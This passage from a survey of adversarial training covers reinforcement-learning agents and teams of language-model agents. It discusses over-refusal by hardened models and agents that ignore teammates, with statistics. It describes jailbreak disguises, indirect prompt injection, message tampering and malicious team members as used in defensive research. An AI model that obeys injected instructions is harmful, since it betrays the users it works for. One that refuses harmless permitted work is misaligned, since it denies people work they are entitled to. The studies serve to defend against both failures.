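| Walker2d | 4,472 → 4,156 | 804 → 2,722 | 14% |
| Ant | 5,687 → 5,596 | −2,580 → 3,164 | 2% |
| Pong | 21.0 → 21.0 | −19.0 → 19.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 31.2 | 4.7 → 12.3 | 27% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 1,220 | 102 → 754 | 12% |
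| RoadRunner | 45,527 → 44,156 | 203 → 8,239 | 15% |

The losses in clean performance are mostly small, although some of the differences may reflect which agents were picked, since the scores come from agents chosen for middling performance. Protection against attacks varies much more between games. The hardened agent plays Pong almost perfectly under attack, but in RoadRunner it still loses more than four-fifths of its clean score.

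On HalfCheetah, an agent trained only to act consistently (SA-PPO) earned 3,632 without attacks and 2,512 under attack. WocaR did better on both, so most of SA-PPO's clean loss was avoidable. Liang and colleagues say WocaR can always find policies that beat other robust agents on both measures. Their main results don't show this for Walker2d, where RADIAL earned 5,251 without attacks, about 1,100 more than WocaR, but only half as much as WocaR under attack.

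The weight also needs a schedule. Liang and colleagues start it at zero and raise it during training. For Atari, they keep it at zero for the first two million of six million steps, so the agent begins to learn the game before attacks affect its training.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A fixed limit on attack strength doesn't account for the agent's situation. A false reading that does little harm on open ground may make it impossible to cross a narrow bridge. If the bridge is the only route, an agent that never gets across can't learn what lies beyond it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength to each situation.

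Let $Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)$ be the best return achievable without attacks after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best achievable under the strongest attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if the best achievable return under it is at least

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)$$

With α = 1 the attack may do no harm, and with α = 0 the only restriction is the original limit.

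Suppose the original limit lets the attacker shift an observation by up to 0.3. On the bridge, the achievable return falls steadily from 10 to 0 as the shift grows to 0.05, and stays at 0 for larger shifts. If α = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 6, so the largest permitted shift is 0.02. On open ground, the achievable return stays at 10 until the shift reaches 0.2, then falls steadily to 8 at a shift of 0.3. The attack must leave a return of at least 9.2 there, so the largest permitted shift is 0.24.

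Nobody knows the best achievable returns in a complex task, so the training method estimates them using a reference policy, a copy of the agent that follows its changes with a delay. For attacks on observations, it works as follows:

1. Start with a trained agent, its reference copy and two critics. One critic estimates the return if attacks keep a constant strength. The other estimates the return if the current attack has a given strength and all later ones are reward-preserving.
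2. At each step, try 40 strengths, from the maximum downwards. Find the largest one at which the estimated return still meets the α requirement.
3. Draw the actual strength at random from an exponential distribution that exceeds this value only 1% of the time. Shift the observation in a harmful direction by that amount.
4. Let the agent act on the false observation, and train it on the results.
5. Update both critics with the new data, move the reference copy slightly towards the agent, and return to step 2.

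Most attacks are much weaker than the permitted maximum. Attack strength is drawn from an exponential distribution in which 1% of draws exceed the maximum, so the average before those draws are capped is the maximum divided by 4.6, or about 22% of it. The agent therefore often trains in nearly normal conditions.

Schott and colleagues prove that if the strongest attack would reduce every return to the same minimum, reward-preserving attacks don't change which actions are best, because they shrink all returns towards that minimum in the same proportion.

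Weakening the attacker can change which bridge is better. If we ignore a correction term in the exact condition, the narrow bridge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 at α = 0.6 and the wide bridge is worth 7.6, so the agent should take the wide one. At α = 0.8, the values are 8.4 and 7.8, so it should take the narrow one. These would also be the average returns if attacks happened 40% and 20% of the time, respectively, so 1 − α works roughly like an assumed attack frequency.

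The experiments used one task, HalfCheetah, with three seeds per setting. The agent first trained for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million more with attacks. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 gave the best results.

Agents trained at one constant strength were robust at that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Training on strengths drawn evenly from a range gave broader robustness, but the reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 had higher returns with and without attacks. In further tests, agents specialised for a particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength, but worse without attacks or under stronger ones. The returns appear only in graphs, so the rankings are clearer than the size of the differences.

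Adapting attack strength to the agent's situation may not have caused the improvement. The reward-preserving agent also trained mostly on weak attacks with occasional strong ones, whereas the comparison agents trained on constant or evenly spread strengths. A control could test this by drawing strengths from a similar exponential distribution regardless of the agent's situation. The test attacks were either random or calculated from the agent's own networks, so a newly trained attacker might find weaknesses that these attacks didn't expose.

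Schott and colleagues leave teams to future work. In a team, the critical moments would include those when agents depend on one another. If two robots are about to lift a load together, a small timing error by one could ruin the lift, but the same error might be harmless when they work apart. To capture this difference, the critics would have to estimate the whole team's return.

### A defence against one attacker

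Training against a single attacker can produce a defence that works only against that attacker. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies* with a contest between two simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play against older versions of its opponent, and normal blockers beat it in 48% of games.

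The experimenters froze the runner's policy and trained an adversary to block it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had. The adversary won about 87% of games without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, which could sense the position of its opponent's joints, fell over without being touched.

They then continued training the runner, with the adversary as an opponent, and the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the hardened runner won at least as often as the first had against the original runner. In slides on the work, Gleave and colleagues report that a new adversary won 88% of games against a hardened runner and 76% against the original.

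The hardened runner won about 90% of games against the first adversary but 12% against a new one, so a test with only the first would have overstated its robustness. The new adversary tripped the runner instead of making it fall from a distance, which Gleave and colleagues take as a sign that hardening had made the runner harder to confuse. They suggest that repeated rounds of hardening might protect against a range of adversaries.

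Specialisation also occurs when the attacker keeps learning during training. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Ant, agents trained with ATLA and PA-ATLA did about equally well against an older type of learned attacker, scoring 3,765 and 3,694. Against PA-AD, which only the PA-ATLA agent had faced in training, the ATLA agent scored 220 and the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,986. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA robot learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect was overfitting to its attacker. The WocaR robot, trained without a learned attacker, lowered its body instead.

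Training against some attackers may produce more general defences than training against others. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains attackers using a model that imitates the victim, and reports that retraining victims against these attackers made them substantially more resilient to attackers trained with other algorithms. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a test against the attackers used in retraining, but weaker than a test against newly trained attackers.

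### Training against a pool of attackers

One way to increase variety is to keep a pool of attackers and draw from it during training. Gleave and colleagues propose continually adding new agents to the pool and training against each fixed opponent for a long period. The group training that outperformed RARL against new attackers used a similar idea.

A pool of attackers adds little if they all attack in the same way. ROMANCE, a 2023 method for cooperative teams, evolves a set of attackers that are damaging and different from one another, then trains the team against them.

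Attacks on a team can also vary in more ways. In a team of ten, an attacker who can control two members has 45 pairs to choose from before deciding what they should do. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* that the space of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of agents. A pool that covers most useful attacks on a two-agent team may therefore cover very few of those on a large team.

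Developers can check whether a pool is varied enough by hardening separate copies of a team with one, two, four and eight attackers, using the same total number of attacked episodes. They then train fresh attackers against each copy. If the fresh attackers do as much damage to the eight-attacker team as to the four-attacker team, the extra attackers may be too similar, or the team may have had too little practice against each one. Developers can distinguish between these explanations by giving the eight-attacker team more episodes.

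### Keeping ordinary episodes in training

A neural network can lose a skill that its training no longer covers. An agent uses the same weights whether or not it is under attack, so an update that improves its response to an attack can also change its ordinary behaviour. If every episode contains an attack, nothing in training corrects that change.

The runner hardened only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker after 20 million steps, at most 3% of the length of its original training. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes a second runner that trained for the same number of steps but faced a normal blocker in half of the episodes. It learned to resist the first adversary about as well, and it lost 57% of games to the normal blocker.

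Mixing therefore prevented most of the forgetting, but the runner's loss rate still rose by nine percentage points. Each pairing played 1,000 games, so luck in individual games is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The cause is less clear, but Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on information that is useful against normal blockers but easy for an adversary to manipulate. However, the result comes from one runner, and no control runner trained for another 20 million steps against normal blockers only.

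For the same reason, teams trained with methods like RADAR need some episodes without hostile members. If one of four agents is always hostile, the other three never learn to divide the work four ways.

Developers should track clean and attacked returns separately, because their average can hide forgetting. Suppose half of the episodes are attacked. If the clean return falls from 100 to 80 while the attacked return rises from 20 to 60, the average rises from 60 to 70 even though the agents now perform worse without attacks.

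The share of attacked episodes also determines what training optimises. If it equals the share expected in use, training optimises the average return the agent can expect in use. But if only one episode in 1,000 is expected to be attacked, matching that share would give the agent too little practice at resisting attacks. Raising the share gives it more practice, but an agent that can't recognise attacks may become too cautious, like one trained among too many hostile partners.

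Methods that adjust attack strength can also cause forgetting because, as an agent changes, it visits situations that the critics have not learned to evaluate. Schott and colleagues warn that attack strength may then drop to zero or jump to its maximum, and the agent may lose its robustness or even its ordinary skill. Their method therefore updates the critics throughout training.

An agent could also use one policy in normal conditions and another when under attack. Gleave and colleagues "masked" a runner by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value.

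| Runner | Wins against a normal blocker | Wins against the first adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

A runner that always knew which opponent it faced could win 52% of games against the normal blocker by using the original policy, and 99% against the adversary by using the masked one. It might be possible to recognise this adversary, because it produced activity patterns in the runner's network that were very unlikely in normal games. Gleave and colleagues list this kind of detection as future work, so the combined result is hypothetical. A new adversary might also learn to behave normally until it attacks, as a traitor in a team can.

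### When hardening pays

Hardening raises a team's average return when the share of attacked episodes exceeds the break-even share, $c/(c+g)$, where $c$ is the return lost in episodes without attacks and $g$ is the return gained in episodes with them. For example, suppose hardening lowers a team's return without attacks from 100 to 90 and raises its return under attack from 20 to 70. Then $c$ is 10 and $g$ is 50, so hardening raises the average return if more than 10/60 of episodes, about 17%, are attacked.

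The gain from adversarial training needs to be measured against an attacker that has adapted to the hardened team. Mixed training lowered the runner's win rate by nine percentage points against the normal blocker and raised it by about 77 points against the first adversary, so it would be worthwhile if more than about 10% of games were against that adversary. It gained the runner nothing against a newly trained adversary, so no frequency of such attacks would justify the loss.

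A weight like WocaR's lets developers choose among several degrees of hardening. Suppose a lightly hardened version of the team scores 97 without attacks and 55 under attack. That is 3 lower than the ordinary team without attacks and 35 higher under attack, so light hardening is better once attacks exceed about 8% of episodes. Full hardening lowers the score without attacks by another 7 and raises the score under attack by another 15, so it is better than light hardening only above about 32%. Light hardening is therefore the best of the three between about 8% and 32%. This range includes 17%, the threshold from the direct comparison between no hardening and full hardening.

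An attack may also cause harm that the task's reward doesn't measure, such as an injury or a data leak. If developers can express this harm in the same units as the reward, they should add the amount that hardening prevents to $g$. Suppose attacks cause 500 points of such harm in 60% of attacked episodes with the ordinary team, but in only 10% with the hardened team. The average harm per attacked episode falls from 300 points to 50, so $g$ rises from 50 to 300. The threshold drops from 17% to 10/310, or about 3%.

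Harm that hardening doesn't prevent leaves the threshold unchanged, because it is the same for both teams. Hardening can also cause outside harm. If cautious rescue robots reach injured people later, the harm from the delay belongs in $c$, even if the robots' reward depends only on how many people they find. If one successful attack could be catastrophic, developers may want to limit its probability directly instead of relying on an average.

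The rule also assumes that both teams are attacked equally often, but attackers may avoid a hardened team. If the ordinary team in the example is attacked in a share $q_O$ of episodes and the hardened team in a share $q_H$, the ordinary team averages $100 - 80q_O$ and the hardened team $90 - 20q_H$. If hardening deters every attack, it gives the higher average once $q_O$ exceeds 12.5%, instead of 17%. If attackers consider the hardened team a more valuable target and attack it twice as often, the threshold rises to 25%.

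## Adversarially training teams of language-model agents

Adversarial training can damage a language model's existing skills. A common form of damage is over-refusal, where the model rejects harmless requests or information because they resemble an attack. In a team, an agent can also reject a benign teammate's message, or read it and ignore it. The few experiments on whole teams report little or no loss of skill, while several single agents have lost a good deal.

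### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, trained a team of language-model agents against attackers that were learning at the same time. The team members, called defenders, had to solve mathematics problems while the attackers tried to make the team produce harmful output. The procedure is:

1. Collect 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets and disguise them with known methods of getting around a model's safety training. Have a reasoning model write out how each disguise works, remove the poor explanations, and train the attackers to imitate the roughly 4,000 examples that remain.
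2. Give the defenders ordinary mathematics problems, and let the attackers rewrite prompts from the starting collection to attack the team.
3. Reward each agent for its response and for the team's final output.
4. Compare each agent's reward with the average for its group, and make responses that did better than average more likely.
5. Go back to step 2. Halfway through training, reduce the weight on safety and raise the weight on solving the problem.

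A defender's reward is

$$R = \alpha s + \beta t + \gamma f$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The last term, $f$, is a small reward for following the required format. An attacker gets $-\alpha s$ in place of the first two terms. In the first half of training, α is 1 and β is 0.5, and in the second half the two weights change places. Leaving out the format, a defender earns:

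| Defender's response | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe but wrong, or a refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Suppose a defender that tries every problem solves a share $p$ of them and gives an unsafe response with probability $u$. In the first half, it gets a higher reward than a defender that refuses everything only if $p > 2u$. In the second half, it needs only $p > u/2$. If attackers can trick it 20% of the time, it therefore has to solve more than 40% of its problems to beat refusing everything in the first half, but only more than 10% in the second. The change of weights should discourage over-refusal, although Pan and colleagues report no run without it to confirm this.

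Step 4 uses what they call a public baseline. An agent's advantage, which determines whether training makes its response more or less likely, is its own reward minus the average for its group in the same episode:

$$\hat{A}_k = r_k - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} r_j$$

Here $D$ is the group of defenders and $r_j$ is the reward of defender $j$. If three defenders earn 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.83. The first two each have an advantage of 0.67, and the third has an advantage of −1.33.

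Taken literally, this formula cancels out any reward that all defenders share, such as one for the team's final output, because the shared reward raises the average by as much as it raises each agent's own reward. If all three defenders refuse, they earn the same reward and each has an advantage of zero, so the episode does nothing to discourage refusal. An attacker alone in its group would also always have an advantage of zero and could never improve. The attackers' prompts became more varied during training, so there were probably several attackers, or the code averages over more than one episode.

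The public baseline still helped in practice. Without it, performance deteriorated late in training, and the defenders' answers became about 13.3% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues interpret this as defensive overcompensation, in which agents write less to avoid risk and leave their tasks incomplete. The decline in performance is consistent with that interpretation, but a model that no longer works through problems would also write less. Counting refusals and missing steps would help distinguish these explanations.

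### Safe answers from unsafe discussions

The experimenters tested teams of three agents built on the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The agents communicated in one of three layouts. In the chain, each agent read only the message from the agent before it. In the tree, two agents exchanged messages and a third summarised them. In the complete layout, every agent could message the other two.

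The teams also faced three kinds of attack. NetSafe gives one agent a malicious character, AutoInject inserts harmful text into messages between agents, and UserHijack alters the user's instructions. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the team's final response was harmful. Contagion is the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. The results for the 7B teams before and after training were as follows.

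| Layout | Attack | Attack success (%) | Contagion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | NetSafe | 21.78 → 0.99 | 40.35 → 19.14 |
| Chain | AutoInject | 13.33 → 0 | 15.00 → 1.11 |
| Chain | UserHijack | 25.58 → 1.67 | 25.58 → 0.56 |
| Tree | NetSafe | 16.83 → 6.89 | 26.98 → 24.42 |
| Tree | AutoInject | 31.67 → 1.67 | 22.50 → 3.89 |
| Tree | UserHijack | 35.00 → 0 | 33.33 → 4.44 |
| Complete | NetSafe | 33.66 → 0 | 43.07 → 2.58 |
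| Complete | AutoInject | 33.33 → 3.33 | 67.78 → 45.22 |
| Complete | UserHijack | 28.33 → 6.67 | 48.75 → 36.11 |

(For AutoInject and UserHijack, the figures are for teams working on AIME, a set of competition mathematics questions.)

Across all the tests, no trained team had an attack success rate above 17.68%, whereas untrained Qwen teams reached 42.57%. Contagion was harder to prevent. It exceeded 35% in six of the 42 results for trained teams, although Pan and colleagues write that their models keep it below 35% in all settings. The highest rate was 50.42%, for the 3B team in the complete layout.

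In that layout, message injection made the trained 7B team give a harmful final response in only 3.33% of cases, although 45.22% of its agents misbehaved at some stage. This may be acceptable for a team that only answers questions, but if the agents could send emails or run code, one of them might do the damage before the team reached its final answer.

A separate guard agent that inspected the team's messages sometimes worked at least as well as training. With a malicious agent in the chain, contagion was 2.72% with a 7B guard and 19.14% with the trained team. The test attacks came from fixed collections of prompts, which may make the protection look stronger than it is.

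### Practice at the task

Pan and colleagues report that the 3B teams lost at most 3% in accuracy on harmless tasks, while the 7B teams improved on all three benchmarks: AIME, GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The largest gain they report is 3.67%. In its abstract at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, *AdvEvo-MARL* repeats that figure and concludes that safety and utility can improve together.

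The differences are small for tests of this size. The AIME set has 60 questions, so a gain of 3.67 percentage points is about 2.2 questions. If the figure refers to AIME, it is probably an average over several runs, since it isn't a whole number of questions. A team that solves 10% of 60 questions has a standard error of about 3.9 points in a single run. The 3B teams' loss of up to 3% is just as uncertain, so it is safest to conclude that the tests detected no clear change in either direction.

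A larger problem is that the defenders trained on 4,000 mathematics problems, while the teams they were compared with had no extra training. If ordinary training on the same problems would have raised the score by 6 points, then the attacks would have lowered the score of a hardened team by 2.33 points even though it gained 3.67 overall. The 7B team's better scores in science and programming don't rule this out, because training on mathematics can improve general reasoning or just the way a model presents its answers.

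The reported runs varied the attackers, the baseline or the way the defenders trained, but none trained a team on the same problems without attacks. Training against attackers that kept learning, rather than a fixed pool of attacks, lowered the attack success rate on NetSafe by 12% and raised task scores by up to 4%. Training the defenders together instead of separately had similar benefits. These comparisons are better evidence that the choice of attacks and joint training matter than that training against attacks improves task performance.

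*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had tried a simpler version, in which the defenders all share one network. A program mutates and recombines attack prompts and keeps those that succeed, rather than training the attackers by reinforcement learning. The team is a chain of an analyst, a solver and a verifier. During training, one of them becomes the attacker, and the experimenters insert attack prompts into its response and those of every agent after it. A safe final answer earns 1 point and a correct one earns another 0.5, so safety counts for more than correctness throughout training.

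| Team | HarmBench attacks that succeed (%) | MATH accuracy (%) | Creative writing score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 69 | 43 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, Evo-MARL | 48 | 48 | 8.6 |
| 3B, untrained | 76 | 57 | 13.8 |
| 3B, Evo-MARL | 68 | 60 | 15.2 |

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and attack success also fell on the two other collections Pan and colleagues tested. The mathematics scores come from only 100 questions, so gains of 3 and 5 points could easily be due to chance. The comparison is again with untrained teams, and training rewarded correct answers, so any real gain could be due to practice.

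### Single agents that lost clean performance

The evidence that adversarial training causes harm is clearer for single agents. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An agent can refuse a harmful request from a user, but here the user's request is legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the hidden instructions while still using the rest of the material. An agent on a team faces much the same problem when it receives a corrupted message from a teammate.

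He and colleagues used two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect injections that worked. They then trained agents on these injections in two ways. In supervised training, the agent saw a task with an injection and learned to copy what the original agent did without the injection. In reinforcement learning, the agent chose its own actions and earned 1 point if it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Both methods also included harmless tasks.

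The experimenters measured clean performance on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work that the agents hadn't trained on. They measured protection on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack not used in training. Two of these kept revising the injection until it succeeded or the attempts ran out. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of the clean tasks and Llama-8B completed 40.21%.

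| Model and source of training attacks | Clean success, supervised (%) | Clean success, reinforcement (%) | Attack success, supervised (%) | Attack success, reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 49.48 | 54.64 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 53.61 | 60.82 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 58.76 | 59.79 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 15.46 | 29.90 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
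| Llama-8B, PISmith | 16.49 | 25.77 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE-Red | 29.90 | 35.05 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Each clean task accounts for about one percentage point. In the worst case, Llama-8B went from 39 completed tasks to 15, a drop far too large to be luck. Qwen3-4B lost between 1 and 12 of its 60 completed tasks. In every row, reinforcement learning preserved more clean performance than supervised training but left the agent easier to attack, so its smaller clean loss may partly reflect weaker hardening.

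He and colleagues suggest a different cause for each method. A recorded sequence of actions gives the agent no guidance once it departs from the recording, and supervised training may teach it to refuse or stop whenever harmless material is phrased as a command, such as an email asking somebody to book a room. In reinforcement learning, one score covers the whole task, so an agent that ignores the injection but stops too early gets 0, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker, although the two need different corrections.

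Their remedy, PIPETTE-Blue, adds a score for each token, a word or piece of a word in the agent's output. During training, the developers know exactly where the injection is. They calculate how likely the agent would have been to write the same token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it:

$$r_{\text{token}} = \log \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

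Training makes a token more likely if its score is above average and less likely if it is below. The agent also learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest material contains instructions and whether every planned step serves the user's request.

With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of the clean tasks and Llama-8B 41.24%, slightly more than before training. For Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The model completed 59.79% of the tasks (58) with the single score alone, 60.82% (59) with the two checks added, and 64.95% (63) with the token scores added as well. These results differ by only a few tasks, so the support for the proposed cause is fairly weak.

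For Llama-8B, the choice of training attacks mattered more. PIPETTE-Red is an attack generator that earns extra reward for strategies unlike those it has already found. With supervised training, replacing PISmith's attacks with PIPETTE-Red's raised clean success from 16.49% to 29.90% and cut attack success from 20% to 5%. Perhaps an agent that sees the same trick in thousands of wordings learns a crude rule that also treats harmless text as an attack. The two attack collections differed in size as well as variety, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

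On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the earlier training method SecOPD lowered clean success from 93.81% to 84.54%, while PIPETTE lowered it only to 92.78%. The stronger of the two adaptive attacks succeeded 30% of the time against SecOPD and 5% against PIPETTE. Most of SecOPD's clean loss was therefore avoidable for that model and those attacks. These comparisons use the original models as baselines, not copies trained only on harmless tasks, so the extra training may have caused some of the losses.

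In a team, losses like these could multiply. Suppose a job needs three agents to succeed one after another, and each succeeds independently 61.86% of the time. The job then succeeds about 24% of the time. If hardening lowers each agent's success rate to 49.48%, the job's success rate falls to about 12%.

### Resisting one attack at the expense of another

A team member may have to keep secrets from outsiders and avoid being misled by them. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained single agents to do both. In some tasks, an agent negotiates for a user with a counterparty that tries to work out private facts, such as the user's maximum budget. In others, it has to make the right choice for the user even though someone has added manipulative claims to the evidence.

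For the negotiation tasks, the agent's reward is

$$R = U - \lambda L$$

where $U$ is its progress on the user's task, $L$ is the share of private information that the counterparty can recover, weighted by how damaging it is, and λ sets the penalty for leaks. The counterparty is another language model that doesn't learn during training. The results for Qwen3-4B show how the penalty and the mixture of tasks affected each skill.

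| Training | Progress on user's task (%) | Leakage (%) | Right choices despite manipulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.47 | 57.74 | 53.74 |
| Negotiation only | 65.97 | 8.87 | 54.63 |
| Manipulation only | 53.02 | 55.63 | 85.97 |
| Both equally, λ = 0.25 | 54.43 | 49.81 | 71.35 |
| Both equally, λ = 0.5 | 57.34 | 25.76 | 62.43 |
| Two negotiation tasks for each manipulation task, λ = 0.5 | 59.51 | 19.04 | 65.74 |

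Doubling the penalty cut leakage by almost half but lowered the share of right choices by nearly nine points. The penalty applies only to leaks, so stronger protection against leaks seems to have partly weakened protection against another attack. But each of the two results comes from a single training run. In the last row, which averages three runs, the share of right choices had a standard deviation of about four points, so the drop in right choices is less certain than the fall in leakage.

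All the versions had the same training budget, so an agent that trained on both kinds of task got less practice at each, which could explain why it fell short of the agents that specialised. Training on two negotiation tasks for each manipulation task, which better matches the number of available examples, improved all three scores compared with the equal mixture. Some of the conflict may therefore come from how training time is split.

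After loyalty training, this agent's rate of missed instructions, a measure of over-refusal, fell from 41.7% to 11.1% on PrincipalBench, a separate set of 108 test cases. Its rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7% to 12.0%. It also scored slightly higher on four tests of mathematics and story understanding, although that check used only one trained model.

Other training did produce the expected trade-off between privacy and task performance. When Huang and colleagues reproduced an earlier method on the same model, leakage fell from 57.74% to 29.22%, but progress on the user's task fell from 52.47% to 38.74%. Training on story writing also lowered both leakage and task progress, because the model's replies became less informative. A fall in leakage alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned what to keep private, since it may just be sharing less information of every kind.

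### Learned distrust

Agents in a team also need to change their minds when another agent is right. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares models trained only to resist harmful persuasion, only to accept helpful persuasion, or on a mixture of the two. Models trained to resist kept their performance when adversarial prompts tried to misinform them or make them abandon an answer. The paper argues that a good conversation partner also needs to accept correction, so it examines models in debates with one another as well as under attack.

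An invented example shows how resistance can protect an agent and still harm its team. Agent B answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, and its partner answers 80% correctly. Their mistakes are independent. They discuss each question before B gives its final answer. A hostile partner always argues for a wrong answer.

| How B responds to arguments | Accuracy with an honest partner | Accuracy with a hostile partner |
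|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 80% | 0% |
| Never gives way | 60% | 60% |
| Gives way only when its partner is right | 92% | 60% |

An agent that never defers to its partner does as well under attack as one with perfect judgement, so an attack test can't distinguish them. With an honest partner, the agent that never defers scores 32 points lower.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* measures accuracy at the start and end of each debate. The difference is a useful measure of coordination because it separates what an agent already knew from what it gained by talking to its partner. In the example, B gains 32 points from an honest partner if it judges arguments well and nothing if it never changes its answer. A hardened agent could start with better answers than an ordinary one and still gain less from the discussion.

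Prompts can also make agents distrustful. In the simulated laboratory of Peigné and colleagues, agents given general warnings rejected some harmless requests that agents given remembered examples of refusing an attack accepted. Showing an agent examples of both messages to reject and messages to accept may help it learn the difference.

### Rewarding agents for improving each other's answers

*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two agents to cooperate on safety instead of training a team against an attacker. In its method, WaltzRL, one agent talks to the user and the other gives it feedback before it answers. The feedback agent's reward depends on how much its suggestions improve the answer. For example, it earns a reward if the first agent drafts a refusal of a harmless question and then answers properly after feedback, but it can gain little if the draft was already good.

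According to *The Alignment Waltz*, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. Over-refusal fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look suspicious. A model that had only become more cautious would have given fewer unsafe answers but refused more harmless requests.

Two comparisons are relevant to how the agents work together. Even before reinforcement learning, feedback reduced both unsafe responses and needless refusals, but the feedback agent intervened too often, and training made it more selective. The second comparison replaced the feedback with a standard sentence, based on the correct label, that told the first agent whether its draft was unsafe or needlessly cautious. This worked less well than WaltzRL, although the label was always right. *The Alignment Waltz* concludes that detailed feedback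 is important, especially for convincing an agent to withdraw an unnecessary refusal.

WaltzRL and AdvEvo-MARL address different dangers, so their attack scores don't show which is better. WaltzRL helps a model respond to difficult requests from users. AdvEvo-MARL also tests a team in which one member is malicious or someone has tampered with the messages. Agents that have learned to follow feedback could be especially vulnerable if an attacker took control of the feedback agent. Training them with some bad feedback might reduce that risk, but could also make them slower to accept good feedback.

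Two other methods use several agents during training to produce one safer model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents *Self-RedTeam*, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The paper reports safety improvements of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks, and proves that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every attack. A model that refused every request would also satisfy this guarantee, so over-refusal needs a separate test.

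*MAGIC* trains a separate attacker to rewrite harmful requests over several turns while a defender learns to recognise and refuse them. According to its abstract, this improves defence without a loss of helpfulness. According to its summary for general readers, the model largely keeps its usefulness on harmless tasks. Both methods train the attacker and defender as opponents and test how well one model answers users, so the results can't show whether several hardened models would work well together.

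### Final accuracy and coordination

Most of these studies measure how well a system completes its task, but only some provide evidence about how much its agents help one another.

| Method | What it trains | Measure on harmless tasks | Evidence about coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEvo-MARL | Team of three | Final accuracy | Indirect: joint training compared with separate training |
| Evo-MARL | Team of three | Final accuracy and writing score | None |
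| PIPETTE | Single agent | Completed tasks | None, since it has no teammates |
| Loyal Agents | Single agent | General skills and missed instructions | None, since it has no teammates |
| Persuasion-balanced training | Single models | Accuracy in debates | Accuracy before and after discussion |
| WaltzRL | Pair of agents | Over-refusal and general skills | Effect of feedback and how often it occurs |

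The contagion rate in AdvEvo-MARL measures only how much unsafe behaviour spreads between agents under attack. A team whose members ignored one another would have a low rate without cooperating. Joint training could also improve results without improving cooperation, for example by exposing each agent to more varied attacks or strengthening its individual skills.

Final accuracy is especially uninformative when one agent can do the whole task. Suppose each member of an ordinary team solves 60% of mathematics problems alone, and discussion raises the team's score to 70%. Training with attackers on more problems then raises each member's own score to 70% but teaches it to ignore the others. The team still scores 70%, but its members no longer gain anything from working together.

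The reward in AdvEvo-MARL allows a defender to ignore every message, which prevents other agents from misleading it, and still earn the full 1.5 points if it solves the problem alone. Comparing the team's score with the score of its best member working alone would show whether the agents still gain anything from one another. A task that divides necessary information between the agents would be a stricter test, because an agent that ignored the others could not succeed.
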